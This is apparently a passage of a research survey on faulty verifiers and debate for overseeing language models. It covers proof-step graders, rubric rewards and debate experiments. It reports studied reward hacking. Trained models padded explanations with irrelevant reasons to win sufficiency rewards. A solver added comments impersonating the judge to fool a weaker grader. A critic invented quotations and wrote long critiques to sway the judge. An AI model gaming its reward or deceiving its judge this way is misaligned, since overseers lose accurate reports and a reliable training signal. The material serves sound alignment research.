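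### When a true step lacks a reason

Graders also disagree because their builders use different rules. For example, a proof might state without explanation that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², which is true but which a strict reader might want proved. Zheng and colleagues count a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) marks the first step that the proof doesn't justify, even if the step is true.

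They get their labels from Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language:

1. A model writes each step of a proof in ordinary prose and again in Lean, without seeing whether the Lean version works.
2. Lean checks the formal steps in order. The prose steps before the first failure count as correct, and the failing step and all later ones count as incorrect.
3. A second model decides whether the failure comes from the mathematics or only from the way the first model wrote the Lean code. The researchers remove failures of the second kind.

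This produced 152,005 labelled steps in 10,634 proofs without human annotators. The researchers then trained two copies of a 4-billion-parameter model to grade prose, one on these labels and one on Lightman and colleagues' human labels. The copy trained on these labels did better on four of five benchmarks, by 4 to 14 percentage points, but scored 74.9 on ProcessBench, where the copy trained on human labels scored 83.0.

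Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suspect most of this gap comes from the labelling rule. Cases where their grader flagged an earlier step than ProcessBench's experts rose from 158 to 379 in a longer training run. But they haven't checked whether those early flags fall on true but unjustified steps, and ProcessBench's short solutions also resemble the ones in the human-labelled data.

One proof in the researchers' own benchmark shows why step grading needs a rule for incomplete proofs. The task was to show that a sum of quadratics equals zero at two different numbers. The proof established a useful inequality, introduced a symbol for one of the sums at step 19, and stopped. Four commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, accepted all 19 steps. The researchers mark the last step wrong when a proof stops short. Without such a convention, step labels can't record that the rest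 of the proof is missing.

Labels from Lean are not exact either. Claude Opus 5 reviewed steps that the method had marked as mathematical errors and judged many of them sound, including 13 of 30 in the largest category, unjustified assumptions. If those judgments are right, a grader trained on the labels will learn to reject some sound steps.

### Training on step scores makes solutions shorter

*Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* tests the use of step scores in the training reward. The researchers used GRPO to train a model on mathematics problems with images. One version received a reward only for the final answer. Another also received the average of its step scores, and a third received a separate reward for each step.

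Both versions with step rewards learned to write shorter solutions with fewer steps, and both were less accurate than the version rewarded only for the final answer. The researchers trace this to the grader's training data. In a solution with a wrong answer, the steps after the first error are unlikely to lead to a correct one, so most of them are labeled negative. The grader therefore learned to give low scores to late steps in general.

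Suppose a correct solution has step scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, which average 0.78. If the model reaches the same answer but leaves out the last two steps, the average rises to 0.87. Training then makes the shorter version more likely, even if those steps contained a check that the argument needed.

The researchers ignore the level of the scores and look for sudden drops, measured by the largest relative fall from one step to the next. In the example, this is the fall from 0.7 to 0.6, or 14%. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 if the largest fall is below a threshold and a smaller reward if it is above. A wrong answer earns 0. The trained model averaged 58.2% on six benchmarks, up from 54.7% before this stage, and did better than when it was trained with answer-only rewards.

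This removes much of the incentive to be brief, but it doesn't help the grader detect omissions. A grader that gives 0.99 to the step after the skipped 19 shows no drop in score there.

### Writing down what a complete answer needs

One remedy for a grader that checks only what is written is to write down the completeness requirements and check those too. *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (Zou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this. Suppose a problem asks for every root of (*x*² − 4)(*x* + 1) = 0, and a solution gives 2 and −1. Both satisfy the equation, as the answer 2 did in Yin's example. The system adds the claim "these are all the solutions of *x*² = 4", which fails because −2 is missing.

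One model turns the solution and the problem's goal into an ordered list of claims. A second checks the claims in order, using tools for algebra, logic and exact calculation, and stops at the first failure. A third summarises what went wrong, and a fourth reworks the solution from that point. The system repeats this process for up to three rounds.

On 170 competition problems and four models, average accuracy rose from 42.2% to 63.8%, compared with 50.3% for the best alternative, in which a model criticises and revises its own answer. The system corrected 152 wrong answers and made 5 correct ones wrong. It used about two and a half times as many tokens as that alternative on the one model for which the researchers report both figures. These gains include repairs to ordinary algebra mistakes, so they don't show how much the completeness claims contributed.

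Zou and colleagues prove that a solution is correct and complete if it passes every claim, the individual checks are reliable, and the claims cover everything the problem requires. The last condition is the hardest to meet because a model writes the list of claims. If the list omits a check on the solutions of *x*² = 4, the incomplete answer still passes.

### Asking the judge to repair the proof

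Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, found that judges sometimes overlook a gap in a proof because they make up the missing justification themselves and then accept the proof. Readers also fill in missing steps when they follow a compressed proof, but in these cases the missing argument was the part the proof most needed.

One of their prompts uses this habit as a test by telling the judge to repair the proof, then mark it wrong if the repair took more than trivial changes. This could also separate Madiraju's harmless deletions from serious ones, since restoring a multiplication is trivial but ruling out a missing case may not be.

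An AI coding agent wrote this prompt and 11 others during an automated search. With all 12 prompts combined, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, found the right error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs, though the agent had tuned the prompts on those same proofs. Even the strictest prompt caught only 108 of the errors on its own.

Prompts designed to find errors also lead models to reject good proofs, in the worst case 37.3% of them. The researchers therefore ran a second search for a combination of prompts that balances missed errors against wrongly rejected proofs. The resulting combination uses 8 different prompts across 12 calls and accepts a proof if at least 8 calls approve it. This raised the open models' balanced accuracy by up to 9.1 percentage points. But a proof can still pass when four calls reject it, so a gap that only one or two specialised prompts can detect may get through again.

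Making the judge stricter about each step is a poor substitute. When prompted to grade strictly step by step, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs but rejected many correct ones. Naik and colleagues suggest that judges that read this way may miss how a proof's overall structure resolves an apparent problem in one step.

### What formal proof settles

A complete formal proof removes gaps of this kind. To prove in Lean that 23 is the smallest two-digit prime that isn't an emirp, one would have to show that every smaller two-digit prime gives a prime when reversed. No such proof exists, because 19 reversed is 91, which is 7 × 13. Lean would reject a proof that left out 19, however convincing the rest of the argument was.

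Users still have to check that the proof is complete. Lean's "sorry" command stands in for a missing proof, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found it in one training proof that they had labelled correct. A program can easily search for such placeholders.

It is harder to make sure that the theorem matches what people meant. For example, someone might try to verify the faulty `largest`, which starts its maximum at 0, by proving that its output is always at least as large as every number in the list. The function satisfies this. For [−3, −1, −2] it returns 0, which is larger than all three numbers, so a valid formal proof would certify a program that gives the wrong answer. The theorem also needs to require that the output appears in the list.

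Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues discarded proofs when the theorem was badly posed or when the prose and the Lean version differed in meaning. Lean can't detect either problem, so they relied on a language model for both.

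## What does a model learn when it is rewarded for giving sufficient reasons?

The harm a faulty reward does is hard to measure without an exact score to compare the reward with. Zhang's stricter code tests, for example, had faults of their own. Arunkumar and colleagues avoided this problem by building a task in which a program can compute the correct score for every output. They found that a model rewarded for sufficient reasons learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant reasons.

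### Scoring an explanation exactly

The task uses the programs described in the first section, which allow or block an AI agent's request based on ten features. Each program is a list of access rules, and the first rule that matches decides the outcome. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a computer can work out the decision for all of them.

The model receives the rules, a request and the decision, and writes a short explanation. A pattern-matching program then extracts the features the explanation cites.

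Another program, the *oracle*, finds the correct reasons. It tests all 1,024 subsets of the ten features for sufficiency and keeps the minimal sufficient reasons, which are the subsets that are sufficient but would not be if any feature were removed. A request may have several minimal sufficient reasons.

Precision is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient reason. Recall is the largest share of any single minimal sufficient reason that the explanation covers. The true score is the F1 of the two, minus small penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision.

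Suppose a rule blocks a request because the user is not logged in, the message contains credentials, and the destination is a public website. No other rule applies, so these three facts together are the only minimal sufficient reason for the block.

| Facts cited | Sufficient? | Precision | Recall | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three that matter | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two of the three | No | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
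| The three plus five others | Yes | 0.375 | 1 | 0.55 |
| All ten | Yes | 0.30 | 1 | 0.46 |

A sufficiency reward gives a full score to the explanation with eight facts and ranks it above the one with two correct facts. One model trained on this reward wrote an explanation that cited eight features, five of them irrelevant. The sufficiency verifier gave it 1.00, while its true score was 0.55.

### Seven faulty verifiers

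Arunkumar and colleagues made seven faulty versions of the exact verifier:

- *Decision only* checks that the explanation states the right decision and ignores the reasons.
- *Sufficiency* checks how far the cited features guarantee the decision.
- *Recall only* drops precision from the score.
- *Noise* randomly changes whether each feature counts as cited.
- *Merged features* treats some related features as the same.
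- *Missing rule* works from an outdated set of access rules.
- *Language-model judge* uses a language model to extract the cited features.

They audited each verifier without using the model they planned to train. They generated explanations of known quality, including correct, incomplete and padded ones, and compared the verifier's scores with the true scores. Selection error is again the chance that the verifier gives the worse of two explanations the higher score. The *signed gap* is the verifier's average score minus the average true score. A verifier is *optimistic* if its gap is positive and *pessimistic* if it is negative.

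The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with each verifier. The model started with a true score of 0.731 on access rules it had not seen in training. The table shows its score after training, with two figures where there were two runs. The audit figures come from a version run after this training but before the researchers repeated the experiment. An earlier audit on one fixed set of rules gave similar results for most verifiers.

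| Verifier | Selection error | Signed gap | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Decision only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Noise, 5% per feature | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% per feature | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% per feature | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
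| Missing rule | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Merged features | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

### Padding, silence and noise

In the first sufficiency run, the verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. The explanations meanwhile got shorter, so a developer who watched only for long answers would have missed the padding. With the recall-only verifier, the verifier's score likewise reached 0.974 while the true score fell to 0.692.

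The decision-only verifier soon gave every explanation full marks. The training algorithm learns from score differences within a group, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

Noise weakened the training signal. With a 15% chance of misreading each feature, the verifier gets at least one of the ten features wrong in about 80% of explanations, which is much harsher than reversing 15% of test results. The damage also depended on the training settings. In an earlier setup that didn't limit the size of updates, the true score collapsed to 0.083 under the same noise.

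The verifier with a missing rule did no measurable harm, although its scores were well below the true ones. Subtracting the same amount from every score in a group leaves the differences unchanged, so inaccurate scores can still train the model correctly if they rank the explanations in the right order. Merging features was also mostly harmless, though one of the two runs with merged features lost slightly more than the researchers had allowed for.

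The language-model judge also did no measurable harm in its single run. But it only extracted the cited features, and the oracle still determined which ones mattered, so this run provides little evidence about judges that must identify the important features themselves.

### The direction replicated, but not the size

Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a formula to these results:

damage ≈ β × selection error × share of steps that taught the model something

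Damage is how far the true score ends below the average for exact training. The multiplier β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, the predicted damage is 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547, or 0.21, close to the actual damage of 0.20.

For the same amount of ranking error, optimistic verifiers did about 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones. The proposed explanation is that an optimistic verifier rewards a bad habit the model can learn, such as padding, while a pessimistic one mostly wastes good examples.

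The researchers then rewrote the training software and repeated the experiment with different settings and a second small model. The sufficiency reward lowered the true score in all ten comparisons, and by more than two standard errors in seven. Optimistic verifiers again did more damage for the same ranking error, this time by a factor of 3.2, though the 95% interval was 1.0 to 10.5.

The damage was smaller in the repeats, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096, than in the original runs, where it averaged 0.218. For the first repeat, the formula predicted 0.311 and the actual figure was 0.084. Differences in numerical precision and in the number of trainable parameters didn't explain the gap. When the second model had more preparatory training, the damage from padding rose from 0.017 to 0.087. A model may need some skill at the task before it can exploit the reward.

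These results all come from models of about 4 billion parameters explaining access rules. The researchers also tried training on real public policies, but these were too easy to give a useful measure of damage. Results could differ for larger models or less structured explanations.

### Correct checks can still reward padding

*Procedure without Judgment* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, found padding even when every individual check was correct. In this version, the model isn't shown the access rules. It can query the decision on an altered request, or whether a set of facts is sufficient, and has 30 turns to find a minimal sufficient reason.

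The first reward summed several correct measurements, including recall, precision and sufficiency. When three facts mattered, citing an unnecessary fourth lowered the reward by about 0.24 out of 1, while leaving out one of the three lowered it by about 0.53. A model that was unsure whether a fact mattered could therefore often expect a higher reward by including it. Within 25 training steps, the share of exactly minimal answers fell from 58% to 33%, and the average number of unnecessary facts rose from 0.5 to 2.0.

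The researchers then gave half the reward for an exactly minimal answer and subtracted a penalty for each surplus fact, so citing an unnecessary fourth fact lowered the reward by about 0.59. This removed the incentive to pad but did not reliably teach the model to find minimal answers. Its accuracy on new requests rose only from 53% to 56% in one run and fell to 6% in another.

A necessity test can find a minimal reason directly. The test starts with all ten facts and removes each in turn, putting it back only if the remaining facts are no longer sufficient. The facts left at the end form a minimal sufficient reason.

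A small model trained on 2,000 examples of this procedure found a minimal reason for 92% of requests under the access rules it had trained on. Under three unfamiliar policies, 94% of its answers were sufficient but only 48% were minimal. It had learned a fixed routine of checks that did not work as well under the new ones.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model, improved without extra training when given one added sentence instructing it to remove any fact whose removal left the decision unchanged. Its accuracy on the original rules rose from 58% to 75%, and with the same instruction it was right on all 47 requests under the three unfamiliar policies.

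### Rubrics reward what someone thought to list

For open-ended questions, developers often grade answers with a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. A language model checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. This is much like the recall-only reward, because adding material can raise the reward, and material that no criterion forbids often doesn't lower it.

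*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) separates two causes of failure. The verifier may wrongly mark a criterion as met, or it may correctly apply a rubric that leaves out something important.

They trained models on medical and scientific questions and compared each verifier with a panel of three stronger models. With a weak verifier on medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the verifier's newly credited criteria early in training and 65% later. The most common error was accepting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. With a stronger verifier, the share of unanimous rejections stayed between 15% and 21%.

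Even with the stronger verifier, training made answers more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. Judges using the medical rubrics preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but the same kind of judges without the rubrics preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%.

The rubrics help explain why. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to checking accuracy or avoiding unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer should include is easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, because the researchers did not vary the balance of criteria.

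Checklists can work much better when the user's request states the requirements. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to follow instructions about things such as format, length and keywords. If a user asks for three bullet points, a mention of Paris and no use of the word "travel", an answer that meets two of these requirements gets a reward of 0.67.

Performance on IFEval, a test of such instructions, rose from 73.9% to 85.0%. Training with exact programmed checks gave 88.9%. In shorter runs with the same verifier, replacing checklists written by a language model with the true requirements raised the score from 84.0% to 86.6%.

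Partial credit still rewards omissions, since the answer that earns 0.67 did not do everything the user asked. Dash and colleagues show that the benefit of less noisy scores can outweigh this bias only if the bias is small enough. IFEval tests only stated requirements, so these results can't show whether the answers got worse in other ways.

### Making up for a missed decision

When a score adds up separate criteria, a model can make up for a serious omission with easy extras. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives a medical example where the advice to call an ambulance comes more than 2,000 characters into the answer. Rubric training raised a model's coverage of the listed criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria, written by doctors to test whether the answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

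Making the answers 42% shorter raised the second score only to 27.1. Grouping the same criteria, so that a group counted only if the answer met every criterion in it, raised the score to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. The reward still added up the groups, so a model could make up for failing one group by satisfying another.

### Adding precision to the reward

The most direct remedy for padding is to reward precision as well as recall. This is straightforward when someone has a complete list of what the answer needs. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer chemistry questions by calling software tools, with a known list of correct calls for each question. The correct answers needed about three calls on average. A model rewarded only for recall could score well by calling every available tool, so they also designed an F1 reward, which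 falls when the model makes unnecessary calls.

Open-ended answers have no such list, so *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to estimate precision. The model checks whether each sentence is true and whether it helps meet a rubric criterion. Sentences that address the same criterion split one point of credit equally. If four sentences repeat the same advice, each gets a quarter of a point and may fall below the threshold for being necessary. Precision is the share of sentences that are both true and necessary, and the reward is the F1 of precision and rubric coverage.

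The table shows results on medical questions. The win rate is how often a judge without the rubric preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Rubric coverage | Precision | Win rate | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Rubric coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Coverage, plus criteria against padding and errors | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
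| Coverage and precision | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

Adding two general criteria against padding and errors barely helped, probably because they were only two items in a long list. Making precision half of the F1 score had a much larger effect, though it slightly reduced coverage.

A precision reward has to measure whether each statement is needed as well as whether it is true. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a reward for factual precision raised precision by 24.7 percentage points, but judges preferred the trained model's answers only 43.5% of the time. The model had added true statements that were less relevant to the question. Adding relevance to the reward raised this win rate to 54.4%.

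Even when precision is measured correctly, an F1 score can hide padding if most of the available facts matter. If two of three facts matter, citing all three gives an F1 of 0.80. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested six models on real access policies, the model trained on sufficiency cited nearly everything and had the highest average F1, though the differences were within the margin of error. Its precision was among the lowest, so reporting precision separately would have revealed the padding.

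### When nobody can compute precision

It is hard to decide what is necessary in an open-ended answer. Ryu and colleagues used a language model as a grader, and it agreed only moderately with stronger models about necessity, with a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.70 for factual accuracy. Their method also defines necessity by the rubric, so if the rubric omits an important warning, a sentence that gives the warning may count as padding.

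The oracle for access rules can test every possible request, but this is impractical for large neural networks because the number of combinations doubles with each additional yes-or-no input, reaching about 10³⁰ with 100 inputs. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that checking whether a set of inputs is sufficient is co-NP-complete for standard multilayer networks, which means no known method can do it quickly in every case. Finding the smallest sufficient set is thought to be harder still.

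Researchers can test a sample of changes instead, or delete one claim at a time and see whether a score falls. But if another model computes the score, the score may depend on a false claim, as happens when an NLA uses a private code. The deletion test would then count that false claim as necessary.

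## Can a debate judge notice what neither side says?

In Yin's mathematics example, the verifier passed an answer that was missing a solution. An opponent who could win by pointing out the missing solution would have had a reason to look for it. Debate relies on this incentive. The judge doesn't have to think of what is missing, but one of the debaters has to notice it, gain by raising it and convince the judge.

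### One path through a large argument

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly:

1. Two AI systems see the same question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
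4. The winner's gain equals the loser's loss, and training makes winning strategies more likely.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate over where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge likes the sound of Bali, so Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who heard only "Bali" might have forgotten about the passport.

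The debate proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that holds, a debater's best strategy is to tell the truth and look for whatever the other side left out.

The judge can then settle a large question by checking one small point. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are up to 1,048,576. She gives a count for the whole range and for each half, and the judge checks that the halves add up. If the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong, so her opponent Bob picks out a wrong half. Alice splits that half in the same way, and after 20 splits they disagree about a single number, which the judge checks for primality.

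Let *H* be the judge's verdict on a question *q*. If only Alice speaks, she wins when ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*), meaning that some argument *x* convinces the judge. If Bob can reply, she needs ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), an argument that still convinces the judge after any reply *y*. With enough rounds and perfect debaters, a judge with limited time can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

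In a real debate, the judge hears only the reply Bob chooses. The judge in the prime-counting example never checks the rest of the range, and trusts the count there only because Bob would have attacked any part he knew to be wrong.

### Two true quotations and a missing third

Irving and colleagues note that debate needs some evidence that the debaters can't fake. For example, debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if the judge can't see the coin.

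"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs competed to convince an image classifier by revealing one pixel at a time, and neither could alter a pixel. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy with six pixels from 59.4% to 88.9%.

In debates about a text, the equivalent is a quotation that software has confirmed as genuine. Suppose a story contains these three sentences:

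> Mara took the engine-room key from its hook after dinner. By morning, the engine was dead. She had found the fuel line already cut, and had locked the door so that nobody would start a fire.

The question is whether Mara disabled the engine. Alice argues that she did and quotes the first two sentences. Both quotations are genuine, so they pass the check, but together they point to the wrong answer. Alice's evidence has perfect precision but a recall of two thirds, because it omits one of the three relevant sentences.

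Bob can correct this by quoting the third sentence. Debate formats often rely on the opposing debater to do this. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), for example, instructed debaters to give a source for each highlighted piece of evidence and to prioritise sources that strongly supported their own side.

### Why silence can be informative

Economists have studied when people reveal facts they would rather hide. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed a salesman who can withhold information about a product but can't lie about it. The buyer can get the salesman to reveal everything by assuming that anything he withholds is very unfavourable.

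Suppose every seller has an inspection grade from 1 to 5, each grade is equally common, and buyers pay according to the grade they expect. If every seller stays silent, buyers expect the average, which is 3. Sellers with a 4 or 5 can do better by showing their grades. Buyers then expect a silent seller to have a grade from 1 to 3, with an average of 2, so sellers with a 3 show theirs as well. That lowers the average for silent sellers to 1.5, so sellers with a 2 follow. Only sellers with a 1 stay silent, and buyers can infer their grade.

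This works only if disclosure costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the seller is withholding something. Suppose half the sellers never had an inspection, and their products are just as good on average. A silent seller may now have no grade to show. Buyers will expect about 2.6 from a silent seller, so sellers with a 1 or 2 can keep hiding their grades.

A debate judge is often in the same position as these buyers. A judge who hasn't read the story doesn't know that the third sentence exists, so they can't penalize Alice for leaving it out.

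Milgrom and Roberts showed in 1986 that competition can make up for a judge's lack of scepticism. A judge who takes evidence at face value will still decide correctly if, whenever the judge is about to make a mistake, some informed party prefers the right decision and can prove the relevant facts. Bob meets this condition if he has found the third sentence and can quote it.

### When the opponent stays silent too

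AI debaters may fail to meet this condition because they share a blind spot. Irving and colleagues proposed training by self-play, in which a model debates a copy of itself. As with the two checks for dangerous models described earlier, a critic adds little if it makes the same mistakes as Alice. A copy of Alice may overlook most of the flaws that she overlooked when she wrote the answer. It has a better chance of finding flaws that Alice knows about and is hiding, because it probably knows about them too.

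Sometimes neither debater gains by mentioning a fact. In the holiday debate, Hawaii might be better than both Alaska and Bali, but Alice would lose if she switched to it after Bob had beaten her first answer. Irving and colleagues expect training to solve this, because an agent that doesn't open with the best destination will lose to one that names a better place. This can only work if at least one debater knows about Hawaii.

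The judge also has to recognise the missing fact as important. A debater who can't explain why it matters, or who runs out of space, may lose despite being right.

### Debates about a story the judge can't read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate with people in every role. The questions were about long science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. In each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story, so a round revealed at most about 1.8% of an average story.

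The judge decided when to stop, and the scoring discouraged both overconfidence and delay. A judge who assigned probability *p* to the right answer after *t* extra rounds scored log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*.

Debate was compared with *consultancy*, in which the judge talks to a single expert who defends the right answer in half the conversations and a wrong answer in the rest. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and debates were about a third shorter.

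The judge's errors give a rough measure of how often omissions went unnoticed. In 46% of the debates that the judge got wrong, or about 7% of all debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In consultancy, 52% of the errors, or about 14% of all sessions, happened because the expert obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent therefore seems to reduce this problem but not eliminate it, although the two categories are not exactly the same.

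Judges caused some of the other mistakes by ending debates too early. In a third of the debates they got wrong, they had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their minds, so the debaters had no chance to respond to their final reasoning.

Debate did no better than consultancy when GPT-4 played the experts. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not yet have been good enough at arguing or deceiving. In 2024, Khan and colleagues did find gains with language models as both debaters and judges. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage. Some of the benefit in these experiments therefore comes from finding evidence for the judge rather than helping the judge evaluate it.

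### A critic has to know more than the judge

Elasky and colleagues removed this advantage by letting the judge see the whole problem. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its solution and there was no critic.

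The judge's score is macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for identifying correct and incorrect solutions. The table also shows how often the judge had checked the solution itself in a sample of cases where its verdict was right.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
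| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the three pairs where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge often summarised what the debaters had written instead of checking it. With only five pairs, this explanation is still a hypothesis. The first gain in the table fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

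Where debate helped, it mainly reduced false positives. The judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often, while their false negative rate barely changed. For example, a critic might give an input that makes the program fail, and the judge can then try it. This would expose the bug in `largest` if the critic thought of a list of negative numbers.

The judge's performance was within three points of the critic's in each of these three pairs. The critics mostly erred by approving wrong solutions, so the judges probably missed many of the same errors. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. A judge who sees one independent critique gets most of the benefit of debate, at least when debate is used only to check an answer, not to train a model.

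### People who start with the wrong belief

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) examines whether debate can overcome a judge's prior beliefs. In its experiments, 507 people chose between a true and a false statement on scientific and technological topics such as supersonic aircraft, then read a debate and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who each had three turns of up to 100 words.

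Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. With a single consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a statistically significant change. Debate helped, but many people still had the wrong answer after these short exchanges, and guessing would have been right half the time.

Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance.

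Combining several judges could help if they notice different things. A weighted vote raised human accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method of combining AI judges produced a significant improvement, even with larger panels. In panels of copies of one model, the only correct judge changed its answer to match the others more often than the only incorrect one did. In panels of different models, the only incorrect judge did so more often.

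### Training a model against a critic

A critic may matter more during training, when a model has many chances to learn how to fool the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with competition-style mathematics problems. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash played both Alice, who wrote solutions, and Bob, who criticised them. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that didn't change during training.

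The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. If six favoured Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob 0.25. In the baseline, the judge saw only Alice's solution. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in a third version that rewarded correct answers directly.

In the baseline, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and by 30% through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. With Bob present, these comments did not become common, and her accuracy stayed near its peak.

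Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with debate, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% in the baseline. It was 77.3% with rewards for correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and the baseline. Keeping accuracy near the peak is probably more valuable than raising the peak, because developers who can't measure accuracy don't know when to stop training.

Bob often won by pointing out steps that Alice had skipped or failed to justify. Madiraju found that judges seldom notice such omissions when they read a solution alone. But Bob also learned to complain about harmless ambiguities in the question, even when the researchers instructed him to confirm correct solutions.

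When the researchers didn't limit the length of his critiques, Bob quickly learned to win almost every debate by writing long ones. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle omission. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will usually learn to exploit the judge unless the rules constrain it. They note that concurrent work by Wells and colleagues found that debate training raised accuracy while critics increasingly fooled the judge.

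With a weaker judge, Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. Checking quotations automatically would catch some of this. Letting Alice reply raised her accuracy almost to its level with the stronger judge.

When Kenton and colleagues tried critics that didn't learn alongside Alice, the results were no better than the baseline, even though using a different model as the critic might help avoid shared blind spots.

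When the researchers rewarded Bob for leading the judge to the correct verdict, he improved only slowly, even though he could learn to identify wrong solutions himself. So a debater can know that something is missing and still fail to convince the judge.

### A flaw that nobody can locate

Bob may also know that Alice is wrong without knowing where, and then he can't help the judge find the error. Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps, the conclusion depends on all of them, and exactly one is false. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding the false one. For a 95% chance, the judge would have to check 950.

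This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with prime numbers. A quick test can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. But if the number is the product of two very large primes, no known method can find them in a reasonable time.

Alice falsely claims that such a number is prime. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows from the quick test that one of them does, but can't tell which. If he picks a range at random, Alice will probably be right about it.

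In this case, Bob could explain the quick test to the judge. Other cases may have no such test, and a sound argument can also be long. When Bob says "there must be a mistake somewhere", the judge can't tell whether he has a good reason or is trying to discredit a correct argument. This problem appeared in earlier experiments with human debaters.

The PSPACE result avoids the problem by assuming the debaters have unlimited computing power. Researchers have since looked for rules that work when that power is limited.

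### Writing out every step

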